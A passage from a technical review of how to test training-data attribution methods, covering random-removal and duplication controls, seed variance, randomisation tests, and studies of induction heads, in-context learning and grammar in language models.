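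Deleting 1,600 random examples, however, lowered the HarmBench score to 0.806. Random deletion weakened refusal more than targeted deletion on all five benchmarks, so the selection advantage had the wrong sign each time. Deleting the examples from the opposite end of the ranking also gave a HarmBench score of 0.825. Luo and colleagues reported no margins of error for these scores, so the small differences may be noise. Even so, the drop from the unmodified model is not evidence that the influence scores found the right examples.

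The effect of changing the training set's size can also hide part of the advantage of selecting examples by score. In Li and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled images, removing the top-scoring tenth raised accuracy, while removing a random tenth lowered it. The benefit of using the scores is the difference between these two results, which is larger than the gain from removing the top-scoring tenth alone.

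Removing random examples sometimes changes almost nothing. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely affected the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models per condition, one for each combination of four sets of starting weights and three data orders.

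Here the total change and the selection advantage are nearly the same, but Paulo and colleagues could only know that after running the control. They also checked whether the shorter training runs mattered by repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of updates, and the results hardly changed.

### Small sets

Another possible reason to skip the control is that removing a small set barely changes the amount of data, so the size-only effect should be close to zero. It often is, sometimes even for large sets. Chen and colleagues found that masking random samples, about as many as in their selected sets, had a negligible effect on induction heads. The heads still grew stronger when the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples in the period under study.

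The number of examples is a poor guide to the size of the effect. In the career-advice experiments, training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Training on 1% produced little, but that is 59 examples, or about four steps at the batch size used, and the normal schedule takes ten steps to raise the learning rate to its peak. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the most influential 1% to keep the number of updates constant, most of the misalignment returned. In the risky-finance test, by contrast, removing a random half of the data cut the misalignment rate by a quarter. A size-only effect measured on one dataset therefore may not hold for another.

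Deleting a small random set can also be followed by a sizeable change in scores. When Luo and colleagues deleted a random 2.5% of their data, the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers safe questions that merely sound dangerous, rose from 0.516 to 0.600. The safety score on a set of jailbreak prompts called Do Anything Now fell from 0.693 to 0.643. Deleting either of the two selected sets changed the XSTest score less. These shifts may be differences between training runs rather than effects of the amount of data removed. But without the random control, the same shift after deleting a selected set would have looked like evidence of influence.

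A smaller $k$ also weakens the effect the experimenter hopes to find. A selected set's effect on the mean shrinks roughly in proportion to $k$, while a random set's typical effect shrinks only with $\sqrt{k}$. For example, if the selected numbers in a set of 100 average two standard deviations above the mean, removing ten of them moves the mean 6.6 times as far as removing ten random numbers typically does, but removing one such number moves it only twice as far as removing a random one. With small sets, the control is therefore less important for correcting for size and more important for measuring what chance can produce.

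### Random duplication

Duplication needs its own random control because random removal and random duplication can have different effects. In the refusal experiments, deleting random examples lowered the HarmBench score, while doubling the weight of the same number of random examples raised it slightly, to 0.853. Repeating examples can also help or harm a model in ways that have little to do with their content.

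Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* that repeating a small random subset of the training data can harm a language model. They trained each model on the same total amount of text. In one series, 90% of the text was new and the other 10% consisted of copies of the subset. When the subset was 0.1% of the total and the model saw it 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size.

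Repeating the subset a few times or very many times did little damage. The damage peaked in between, around the point where the model had memorised the subset. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorisation uses up much of the model's capacity at that point.

The damage was greatest for copying, which induction heads support. With 3% repeated text and the most harmful number of repeats, test loss was as high as for a model up to 15% smaller, but the model copied a paragraph as poorly as one with a third of the parameters. Its induction heads were also weaker. Duplicating random text many times could therefore weaken the heads that an experimenter hopes to strengthen by duplicating selected text. In that case, comparing only with the unmodified model would understate the advantage of selection.

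More recent work describes how the cost of repetition depends on the model and the data. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of language models with up to a billion parameters, making up to 16 passes over the same text. The simplest formula they fitted to the test loss is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

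where $N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ the amount of unique text, $R$ the number of extra passes, and the other letters are constants. The third term falls as $R$ grows, because the model keeps learning from text it has already seen. The last term is the penalty for repetition, which is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. According to this formula, a little repetition lowers the loss if $N$ is below $\beta B U^{1-\beta}/P$ and raises it otherwise. In a more detailed version, the penalty grows faster than in proportion to $R$.

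The training recipe also matters. Raising weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training, from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant $P$ by about 70%. Lovelace and colleagues repeated whole datasets, so their formula does not directly give the effect of duplicating a random subset. But it suggests that a random-duplication control run on one model or recipe may be wrong for another.

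Repeating examples can also help a lot. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. They scored each model by how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 it predicted correctly. Models trained on 100 million different examples, repeated to make 600 million in total, got 27 right on average (37 according to one figure caption). When they showed 50,000 randomly chosen examples much more often than the rest, about 3,000 times each, within the same total, the average rose to 69.

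Charton and Kempe also tried choosing the repeated examples by hand, for instance by favouring small numbers or large divisors. With 50,000 repeated examples, all nine hand-picked sets did worse than the random one. The worst set contained only divisors that are products of 2 and 5. Models trained with it got 54 right, double the original 27, but models trained with random repetition got 69. The size-only effect is therefore a gain of 42, and the selection advantage is −15. In another configuration, where 500,000 examples made up half of the training, one hand-picked set beat random repetition by 13. Charton and Kempe concluded that careful selection had a marginal effect at best. They did not test influence scores, which might choose better.

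*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such gains. In one of its tasks, the label depends on six of 20 binary inputs. A small network learned the task in 1,500 steps from a random sample of 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 steps when every step used all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Training on a small dataset with random labels gave a similar speed-up, so the benefit did not depend on correct labels.

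Liu and colleagues attribute the effect of repetition to accidental imbalances in a small sample. Repetition reinforces these imbalances, which makes some layers grow faster than others and speeds up learning. Adjusting the starting weights or the learning rate of each layer removed much of this effect. They worked with small networks and artificial tasks, though they cite similar findings from fine-tuning language models on mathematics and code.

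A duplication control has to match the number of copies of each example as well as the total number of copies. Showing 1,000 examples 100 extra times adds as much text as showing 100,000 examples once more, but only the first is likely to make the model memorise the examples. If the experimenter duplicates the selected set 100 times, the random set needs 100 copies too, inserted at the same points in training.

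## Variation between training runs and the number of random sets needed

The result of a random control depends on which random set the experimenter draws, since some sets contain unusually helpful or harmful examples. It also depends on the seed, which fixes the starting weights, the data order and the other random choices in a training run. A selected set has done better than chance only if its advantage over the random controls is larger than the variation that the draw and the seed usually produce.

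### Two sources of chance

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the result of one run on a set $S$ with seed $\xi$ as

$$f(S,\xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi)$$

where $F(S)$ is the average over all seeds and $\varepsilon$ is how far this run departs from it. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of $F$ between random sets, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance between seeds for the same set. To estimate both, they trained models on random subsets of three datasets, using several seeds per subset, and recorded the output on single test examples. The last column of the table follows from their median ratios.

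| Model and dataset | Seed variance ÷ set variance | Seed's share of the variance in one run |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 77% |
| BERT, QNLI question answering | 0.19 | 16% |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 text | 0.39 | 28% |

Most of the variation came from the seed for the image model and from the subset for the language models, so an experimenter can't assume either pattern.

If the control consists of $M$ random sets with $R$ runs each, its average has variance $(\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R)/M$. Extra seeds shrink only the second term. Suppose that random sets differ by a standard deviation of $\sigma_F = 1$ point and seeds by $\sigma_\varepsilon = 2$ points, and that there is only enough compute for five control runs. The average then has a standard deviation of 1.3 points with one random set and five seeds, but 1.0 with five random sets and one seed each. For a fixed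 number of runs, using a new random set for each run always gives the more precise average, but at least two seeds per set are needed to separate the two sources of variation.

In the GPT-2 removal test in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, each seed of the random control also draws a new random order of the training blocks, while the influence ranking stays the same for every seed. The error bars on the random control therefore include variation from both the seed and the random order, while those on the selected sets include only variation from the seed.

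Measuring the model can add a third source of variation if the target measure depends on sampled outputs. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own outputs, and tested whether the direction of a gradient could identify the relevant outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one trained model scored 0.624, which counted as a success, but a fresh sample of outputs from the same model scored 0.526, too low to count. None of the three seeds with identical settings met the criterion that the experimenters had fixed beforehand.

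### The randomisation test

The simplest way to compare a selected set with chance is to rank it among random sets. The experimenter draws $m$ random sets of $k$ examples, applies the same intervention to each, and counts the number $b$ that do at least as well as the selected set, meaning that they move the target measure at least as far in the predicted direction. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

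Under the null hypothesis, the scores carry no information about the examples' effects, so the selected set is equivalent to another random draw. The $m+1$ results are then exchangeable, meaning that swapping the selected set's result with any random set's leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. The selected set is therefore equally likely to take any rank, and its chance of ranking in the top $b+1$ is $(b+1)/(m+1)$.

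A selected set that beats all 19 random sets has $p=1/20=0.05$. With fewer random sets, no result can reach 0.05, however large the advantage. By luck alone, a selected set beats a single random set half the time and beats all five of five random sets one time in six. An experimenter who would accept an effect in either direction has to double the p-value, and so needs 39 random sets.

Using $b/m$ instead, the share of random sets that did as well, is a mistake that Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found throughout genomics. With 20 random draws and a threshold of 0.05, it produces false positives 9.5% of the time. It can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant after any correction for multiple tests. In their example, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each, and about 30 genes get a p-value of zero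 even if no gene has any effect. Someone who tests influence scores on thousands of target measures runs the same risk.

Exchangeability depends on how the experimenter draws the sets. We can picture the null hypothesis by shuffling the scores among the examples and taking the new top $k$, which gives a random set. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, proved that a test of this kind keeps its stated error rate if the permitted shuffles form a group. In a group, every shuffle can be undone by another permitted one, and two in a row have the same effect as a single permitted shuffle. They warn against "balanced" permutations, which break this rule and give too many false positives. Drawing the random sets only from the unselected examples is a similar restriction, because it defines the permitted sets by reference to the selected one. This restriction matters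 little when $k$ is a small share of the data.

The selected set and each random set must also have the same number of training runs. If the selected set's result comes from one run and each random set's result is an average over five, the selected set's result varies more than the others and will rank highest too often.

Nineteen extra training runs may take too much compute. With fewer runs, the experimenter can assume that results for random sets follow a normal distribution and use a t-test for a single new observation. With five random sets, the selected set's result must be at least 2.3 standard deviations beyond the random sets' average to reach a one-sided $p$ of 0.05, where the standard deviation is that of the five random results. Vary and colleagues found that a normal distribution was a good approximation for their purposes, though results on their two language tasks departed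 from it even after averaging over seeds. Neither the t-test nor the test with nineteen runs rules out the rare extreme sets that a large dataset may contain.

### How many runs

Suppose the scores of runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of 2 points. The variances of independent runs add, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4+4}=2.8$ points, and a 3-point advantage in one such comparison could easily be due to chance. The difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4/5+4/5}=1.3$ points.

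In the risky-finance test, the EK-FAC selection beat random removal by 1.79 points, with one run each. If scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, an experimenter would need about 20 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of that size at the usual 5% level. This estimate leaves out the choice of random set, which would add to the variation.

More test examples don't make up for too few training runs, because the same randomness in training affects every example measured on one model. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) compared removing top-scoring images with removing random ones, using the same seed for both. The evaluation covers 120 generated images from six repetitions of 20 images each, so the sample size for variation between training runs is closer to six than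 to 120.

### Pairing runs by seed and data order

If the selected and random runs share a seed, some of the random variation is common to both and cancels when the experimenter subtracts one result from the other. If $r$ is the correlation between the results of runs that share a seed, their difference has variance $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2(1-r)$, so pairing doesn't reduce the variance when $r=0$. With $\sigma_\varepsilon=2$ points and $r=0.8$, the difference within a single pair has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which is as precise as comparing the two five-run averages and takes a fifth of the runs.

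*Attributing Cohen's d* (2026) uses this design for models that estimate people's ages. The target measure is how well the gap between estimated and actual age separates patients from healthy people. The experimenters subtracted the random-removal result from the influence-guided one within each of ten seeds and averaged the differences. On average, influence-guided removal did better than random removal at every size they tried.

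Using the same seed does not guarantee the same data order. Suppose a program takes examples from a shuffled list in batches of eight, and the experimenter deletes the tenth. The seventeenth example moves up into the second batch, the twenty-fifth into the third, and so on, so removing one example changes every batch from the second onward. If the program reshuffles the shortened list, the whole order may be different. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that such small shifts can lead training to a quite different solution even with a fixed seed.

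Li, Le and colleagues (2026) avoided the shift in *LoRIF*. LoRIF is an influence estimator that saves storage by compressing each example's gradient. To test it, they chose 50 of 1,024 training texts at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 once on all the texts and once without each of the 50, which took 2,550 runs. Deleting a text shrank its batch from eight texts to seven and left the other batches unchanged. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

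The actual effects, averaged over the seeds, had a rank correlation of 0.40 with LoRIF's predictions and 0.36 with those of LoGRA, an earlier estimator. The 50 texts were not chosen for high scores, so the result applies to ordinary examples. But the margins of error, about ±0.01, come from resampling the test texts and don't include variation between seeds.

Some studies match only part of the randomness between the runs they compare. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with a grammatical construction in its training data and one without. The two models in each pair started from the same weights but were trained on their data in independent orders.

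How much pairing helps depends on the target measure and on how long the runs have trained since they diverged. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 models, with eight seeds and four conditions. For each seed, the four runs had identical weights until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, three of the runs each received text containing a different short passage in place of one of the batch's 256 rows. The fourth run, the twin, kept the original row.

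At the moment of replacement, pairing removed almost all the noise. Although the loss on the batch differed by only 0.000175 between two of the passages, the difference had the same sign for all eight seeds. By the end of training, pairing hardly reduced the noise in the main measure, which was how far the loss rises along a straight line between the weights of a changed model and those of its twin. On this measure, the difference between the same two passages had a standard deviation of 0.0277, and it would have been 0.0286 if the runs had been independent.

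By their figures, a study with eight pairs has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 1.16 times the standard deviation of the paired differences. In the 2-point example, that effect is 3.3 points if pairing doesn't help ($r = 0$) and 1.5 points if $r$ is 0.8.

### Scores that change from run to run

The seed affects the scores as well as the retraining. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) gave an early warning of this in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*. They trained small networks on 1,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1s, changed only the starting weights or only the data order, and correlated the resulting scores.

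| Method | Correlation, different starting weights | Correlation, different data order | Shared top 10%, different starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual removal of single examples | 0.04 | 0.11 | 19% |
| Influence functions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 26% |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.78 | 0.85 | 56% |

Two lists of the top 10% would share a tenth of their members by chance. Even the true effect of removing an example was barely consistent across seeds, although each removal run started from the same weights as the run it was compared with. Karthikeyan and Søgaard concluded that single-run removal effects are a poor standard for judging influence scores, and proposed averaging the scores over several runs.

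Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret such results differently. They treat training on a dataset as sampling one model from a distribution of possible models, and removing an example as shifting that distribution. To predict the shift, distributional attribution takes models trained with many seeds, adjusts each model's parameters by the estimated effect of the removal, and compares the outputs before and after the adjustment. Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution very little, so the correlation between predicted and actual effects in single runs can be near zero even if the predictions are right on average. In one of their experiments, predicted and actual effects were clearly correlated after averaging over seeds.

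They also tested the idea on data pruning by removing 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and retraining an image model. They chose the images either by the scores from one seed or by scores averaged over ten seeds. Both methods raised test accuracy above the accuracy from training on all the data. The averaged scores raised it more, even though the single-seed scores came from the same seed used for retraining.

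An example can also change the spread of outcomes without changing the average much. In a small regression task, removing one point moved the average prediction most, while removing a different point made the predictions vary most between seeds. Comparing averages would miss the second kind of influence. To find it, an experimenter has to run each set with several seeds and compare the spread for the selected set with the spread for the random sets.

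Scores are sometimes more stable. For models of tabular data trained on synthetic tasks, *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports that stability across seeds and checkpoints was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Stable rankings can still be wrong, and according to the paper, influence functions and TracIn can each be reproducible yet disagree with each other.

### Choosing k and the checkpoint after seeing the results

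A p-value is valid only if the experimenter chose the comparison in advance. Someone who tries four values of $k$ and reports the best has up to a 19% chance of a false positive at the 5% level if the four tests are independent, and somewhat less if they overlap.

A second experiment in *LoRIF* shows how much the size can matter. Li, Le and colleagues scored 232,585 blocks of text against each of ten test texts, removed the top or bottom of each ranking, and retrained GPT-2 with three paired seeds. The table gives the change in perplexity relative to training on all the data.

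| Blocks removed | LoRIF's top-ranked | LoRIF's bottom-ranked | LoRIF clearly ahead of LoGRA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 | Neither |
| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 | Bottom only |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 | Bottom only |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 | Both |

The changes include an effect of set size alone, and there was no random control to measure it. But the top and bottom sets are the same size, so the large gap between them shows that the rankings contain real information. It is less clear whether LoRIF beats LoGRA, because the 25% test found a clear difference in both directions but the 128-block test did not. As before, the margins of error leave out variation between seeds.

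The safest remedy is to choose $k$ before the experiment. Otherwise, the experimenter can choose the best size for each random ordering of the data, just as for the influence ranking. Each ordering supplies a set of every size tested, and the experimenter puts the results for different sizes on a common scale and records the best one. Comparing the influence ranking's best result with the best result from each random ordering keeps the randomisation test valid, but it multiplies the number of control runs by the number of sizes.

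The result can also depend on which checkpoint is measured. Fifty steps after the replacement in Speck and Shepard's experiment, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other fluent passage instead. The advantage was about 0.04 nats of loss for both passages and held at all eight seeds. At the end of training, Speck and Shepard could not detect the advantage for either passage. For one passage, the test was sensitive enough that it would probably have detected an advantage of the original size, but for the other it was not.

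Comparing each model only with its unchanged twin would have been misleading. The largest final difference between twins, 0.052 nats, was on a passage the model had never seen, and again all eight seeds agreed on the direction. Speck and Shepard attribute this difference to a drift shared by all the models with a replaced row. They had fixed their main measure and comparison before training any models, but they added the test on the passages themselves afterwards and labelled it exploratory.

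## Pretraining text that shapes induction heads and grammar

Researchers compared targeted removal with random removal on image classifiers before they did so on language models. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) removed images that a classifier had memorised. They defined memorisation as an image's influence on itself, meaning how much more likely the classifier is to label the image correctly if the training set includes it. To estimate this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets.

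About 32% of the ImageNet images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Having less data therefore explains about three quarters of the drop, and choosing the memorised images added the other 0.8 points. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most random images are easy ones that the model doesn't need.

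Two studies from 2026 found clearer advantages in pretraining, when a language model first learns from general text. The first chose text that strengthens a single attention head, and the second chose sentences that support a grammatical rule. In both studies, removing random text had almost no effect.

### Scoring text by its effect on one attention head

An induction head continues a repeated pattern with the help of another head. Suppose that "Priya Raman" occurs early in a text and "Priya" occurs again later. At the position of "Raman", a previous-token head has stored the information that the word before it was "Priya". At the second "Priya", the induction head attends to the earlier position that carries this information and raises the probability that "Raman" comes next. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

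Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions it attends to. The value and output matrices determine what it takes from those positions and how that changes the prediction.

Chen and colleagues needed a target measure for a head's copying ability. They generated sequences in which a random block of tokens repeats, and measured how strongly the head's output favours the correct token:

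$$f_{\text{ind}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\big\langle r^{(m)}_t,\;u_{y_t}\big\rangle$$

Here $M$ is the number of sequences and $r^{(m)}_t$ is the head's output at position $t$ of sequence $m$. The token $y_t$ is the one that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and $u_{y_t}$ is the vector that turns the head's output into a score for that token. Because the tokens are random, a head can do well only by copying.

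They then applied the usual influence formula, but only to the head's own weights. They computed one score for the query and key matrices together, one for the value matrix and one for the output matrix, and added the three. They used EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian for each part. The total score covers only direct effects on the head, so it misses any help a text gives an induction head by strengthening the previous-token head it relies on.

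Chen and colleagues tracked the head during training with a different measure, the prefix-matching score. They drew random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens, repeated each one once, and recorded how strongly each token in the second copy attended to the token after its first occurrence. The score averages this attention over 100 sequences. It depends only on where the head attends, whereas the target measure also depends on what the head writes, so selecting text by the target measure does not automatically change the prefix-matching score. In the smallest model, they also switched the head off and measured how much the correct token's score fell. This test ranked the experimental conditions in the same order as the prefix-matching score.

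### Masking, duplicating and replacing the text

Chen and colleagues trained the four smallest Pythia models and chose one strong induction head in each. They scored every training sample from the period in which the prefix-matching score rose from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5, because scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much computation.

| Parameters | Training steps scored | Samples scored | Samples masked | Copies inserted | Step of insertion |
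|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 900 |
| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 800 |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 700 |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 | 600 |

Masking the selected samples delayed or weakened the induction heads in every model, while masking equally many random samples made almost no difference. Inserting extra copies of the selected samples made the heads form sooner than inserting random samples did. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with previous-token heads, using attention to the preceding token as the target measure, and the effects were in the same direction.

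The masking result held for all eight combinations of model and head type. If the eight were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 256. They are not fully independent, because the models learned from the same text, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

Masking or duplicating the selected samples mostly changed when the heads formed, and the heads eventually reached similar scores either way. The selection advantage is therefore large while one model's heads have formed and the other's have not, and small once both models' scores have levelled off.

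The heads still grew when random masking removed 95% of the samples, leaving about 51 of the 1,024 in each batch, so they do not depend on any small set of texts. Random masking leaves the mixture of text unchanged on average, so the remaining samples still push the weights in roughly the same direction, with more noise. Targeted masking removes the most repetitive text, which changes that direction. This would explain why masking a chosen tenth of the samples can slow a head noticeably while masking a random tenth does almost nothing.

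The replacement test supports the same conclusion. High-scoring samples from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 and 1,900 to 2,000 were each substituted for those from steps 1,400 to 1,500, and all supported the head better than random samples did, by more than three standard errors. The high-scoring samples were also spread evenly over the scored steps, so the training data did not suddenly become more useful when the heads abruptly formed. Chen and colleagues describe a steady accumulation, which high-scoring text speeds up.

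In the 14-million-parameter model, the samples selected for one induction head scored roughly ten times higher on other induction heads than on most heads of other kinds. Masking or duplicating these samples also changed the other induction heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened while others grew stronger, and one head's prefix-matching score fell by 0.26. Tracking a single head in a larger model could therefore make a shift between heads look like a change in the model's overall copying ability.

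*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) used a different kind of score to change the same circuit in a three-million-parameter language model. The score estimates how parts of the model would respond to a small shift in the training data towards each token. Wang and Murfet found a pattern of tokens closely tied to the induction heads and their supporting heads. Giving those tokens more weight made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. Chen and colleagues only delayed the circuit in the Pythia models, possibly because they masked just a tenth of the samples and left plenty of similar text to learn from.

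### Which gains have a random control?

The highest-scoring texts were full of repetition. They included XML files, LaTeX documents, program code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Repetition is a plausible explanation for their high scores, since an induction head is useful only where something repeats. But Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a successful change to the training data does not prove that the explanation behind it was right. The selected texts may share other properties.

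Chen and colleagues tested the explanation with synthetic text. They gave the 2,000 highest-scoring texts from the smallest model to the language model DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote programs to generate new text that followed these patterns. Chen and colleagues inserted this text into the training of all four models and measured the prefix-matching score at the end of the period.

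| Parameters | Synthetic samples | Score, unmodified run | Score with synthetic text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 0.053 (12%) |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 0.051 (11%) |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 0.048 (16%) |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 0.050 (10%) |

These gains of 10% to 16% are measured against an unmodified run, so they include the size-only effect, which could be large in the smallest model. That model's score rises by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 between steps 1,200 and 2,000, or about 0.04 to 0.05 per 100 steps, and 100,000 samples fill about 98 steps. If the score was still rising at that pace when it was measured, the extra training alone could account for most of the gain. Extra training doesn't account for most of the gain in the larger models, where the inserted text filled only 10 to 20 steps.

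Variation between runs or between sets of synthetic text is another possibility. When Chen and colleagues generated text from the 160-million-parameter model's own high-scoring samples, that model gained only 0.013. They take this as evidence that patterns from a small model work well in larger ones. It also shows that the gains from two sets of synthetic text made by the same method can differ by 0.037, most of the gain in the table.

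A further experiment on the smallest model provides part of the missing comparison. It inserted between 12,500 and 100,000 samples, and its design included random, selected and synthetic text. With up to 50,000 samples, synthetic text worked better than selected natural text. Since selected text had beaten random text in the main experiment, synthetic text probably does too at these sizes. With 100,000 samples, the number used in the table, selected text worked better than synthetic text. Both could still beat random text at that size, but comparing them with each other doesn't show whether they do.

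Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, ran a stricter test of synthetic copying text. Each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. They put a snippet before half of the natural texts at the start of training and steadily reduced this share to zero by the end. Every run had the same number of equally sized steps, so the snippets replaced some of the natural text. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using three seeds.

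In the two smaller models, the snippets made induction activity appear two or three layers earlier in the network. At the largest size, the model trained only on natural text had the earlier and stronger induction heads. The snippets also made all three models worse at predicting ordinary text. At a billion parameters, perplexity was 14.9 with snippets and 14.1 without. The Pythia experiments used much less synthetic text relative to a full training run, and Chen and colleagues saw no comparable harm. But the result for the largest model means that text built to exercise induction heads does not always strengthen them more than the natural text it replaces.

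### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later parts better, for example by learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads are the main source of this ability. Much of the evidence was that the two appear at about the same time in training.

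Chen and colleagues tested the link between induction heads and in-context learning by intervening on the training data. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50. A more negative value means the model gains more from the context. Masking the samples selected for induction heads made both the heads and in-context learning worse, and duplicating those samples improved both. They call this direct causal evidence for the link but concede that hidden common causes remain possible.

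A common cause is a serious possibility because the intervention changed the training text, not the heads. Repetitive text could strengthen induction heads and, separately, teach the model other ways of using context. Both would then rise and fall together even if neither affected the other. The random control shows that the selected text affects both measures more than random text does. A common cause would produce the same result, so the control cannot rule it out.

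*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) proposes that in-context learning may arise from pairs of phrases in the same text that follow a similar template. To test this, the researchers replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, continued training existing models on the altered text, and compared their in-context learning with that of models trained on clean text. Tables, code and lists of records contain many such pairs, and they also rank high in influence on induction heads.

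Another difficulty is that the measure depends heavily on copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model without rewarding it for predictions that an induction head could make. They left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it repeated a pair from earlier in the text. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, so they also trained a control with the same number of tokens left out at random.

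After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, the random control 93.5%, and the model trained without the copying signal 13.3%. The size-only effect was therefore 0.2 points and the selection advantage about 80 points. This is strong evidence for the repetition explanation, because the researchers chose the tokens by a simple rule about repetition, without using influence scores.

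The model that lost copying still learned from examples in the prompt in other ways. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks that require the model to produce new information, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries paired with theirs. Average accuracy was 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the one trained without the copying signal. In some tasks, the examples in the prompt happened to contain the right answer. With those examples excluded, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the other model 22.1%.

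The difference in loss between early and late tokens, by contrast, improved suddenly in the ordinary model but got worse in the model trained without the copying signal. When Şahin and colleagues calculated it only for tokens that copying could not predict, the two models were statistically indistinguishable. Chen and colleagues used nearly the same measure, so the joint change they observed may mostly reflect copying, which is what induction heads do by definition.

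The measure of in-context learning can improve even when a model gets worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that switching off most heads other than induction heads in a small model appeared to increase in-context learning. Without those heads, the model was worse at ordinary prediction, so context could improve its predictions more.

Induction heads still matter. Sabry and Belz switched off the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, then compared this with switching off the same number of random heads. In the billion-parameter model trained on natural text, performance on 19 simple in-context tasks fell by 19.5% without the induction heads and by 4.0% without the random ones. This intervention acts on the heads directly, so a common cause in the training data cannot explain the difference.

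However, more induction activity did not improve in-context learning. The snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers of the two smaller models, but these models performed about as well on these tasks as they did with natural text alone. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes most in-context learning to function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples illustrate. Few heads belong to both types, although each type scores fairly high on the measure for the other.

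The evidence supports a link between induction heads and copying, but not the broader claim that strengthening them improves in-context learning in general. However, Şahin and colleagues did not eliminate the heads completely. One head in their model still had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 heads in the ordinary model, so some other abilities might depend on a small amount of induction. Their main comparison used a single seed, though two further seeds gave similar results.

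### Indirect evidence for grammar

Language models can learn grammatical rules from text that contains few or no examples of the relevant construction. They must be relying on indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the construction but are still informative about it. Earlier work showed that such evidence exists by filtering out the direct examples and finding that models still learned the rules. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* uses influence scores to identify the sentences that provide it.

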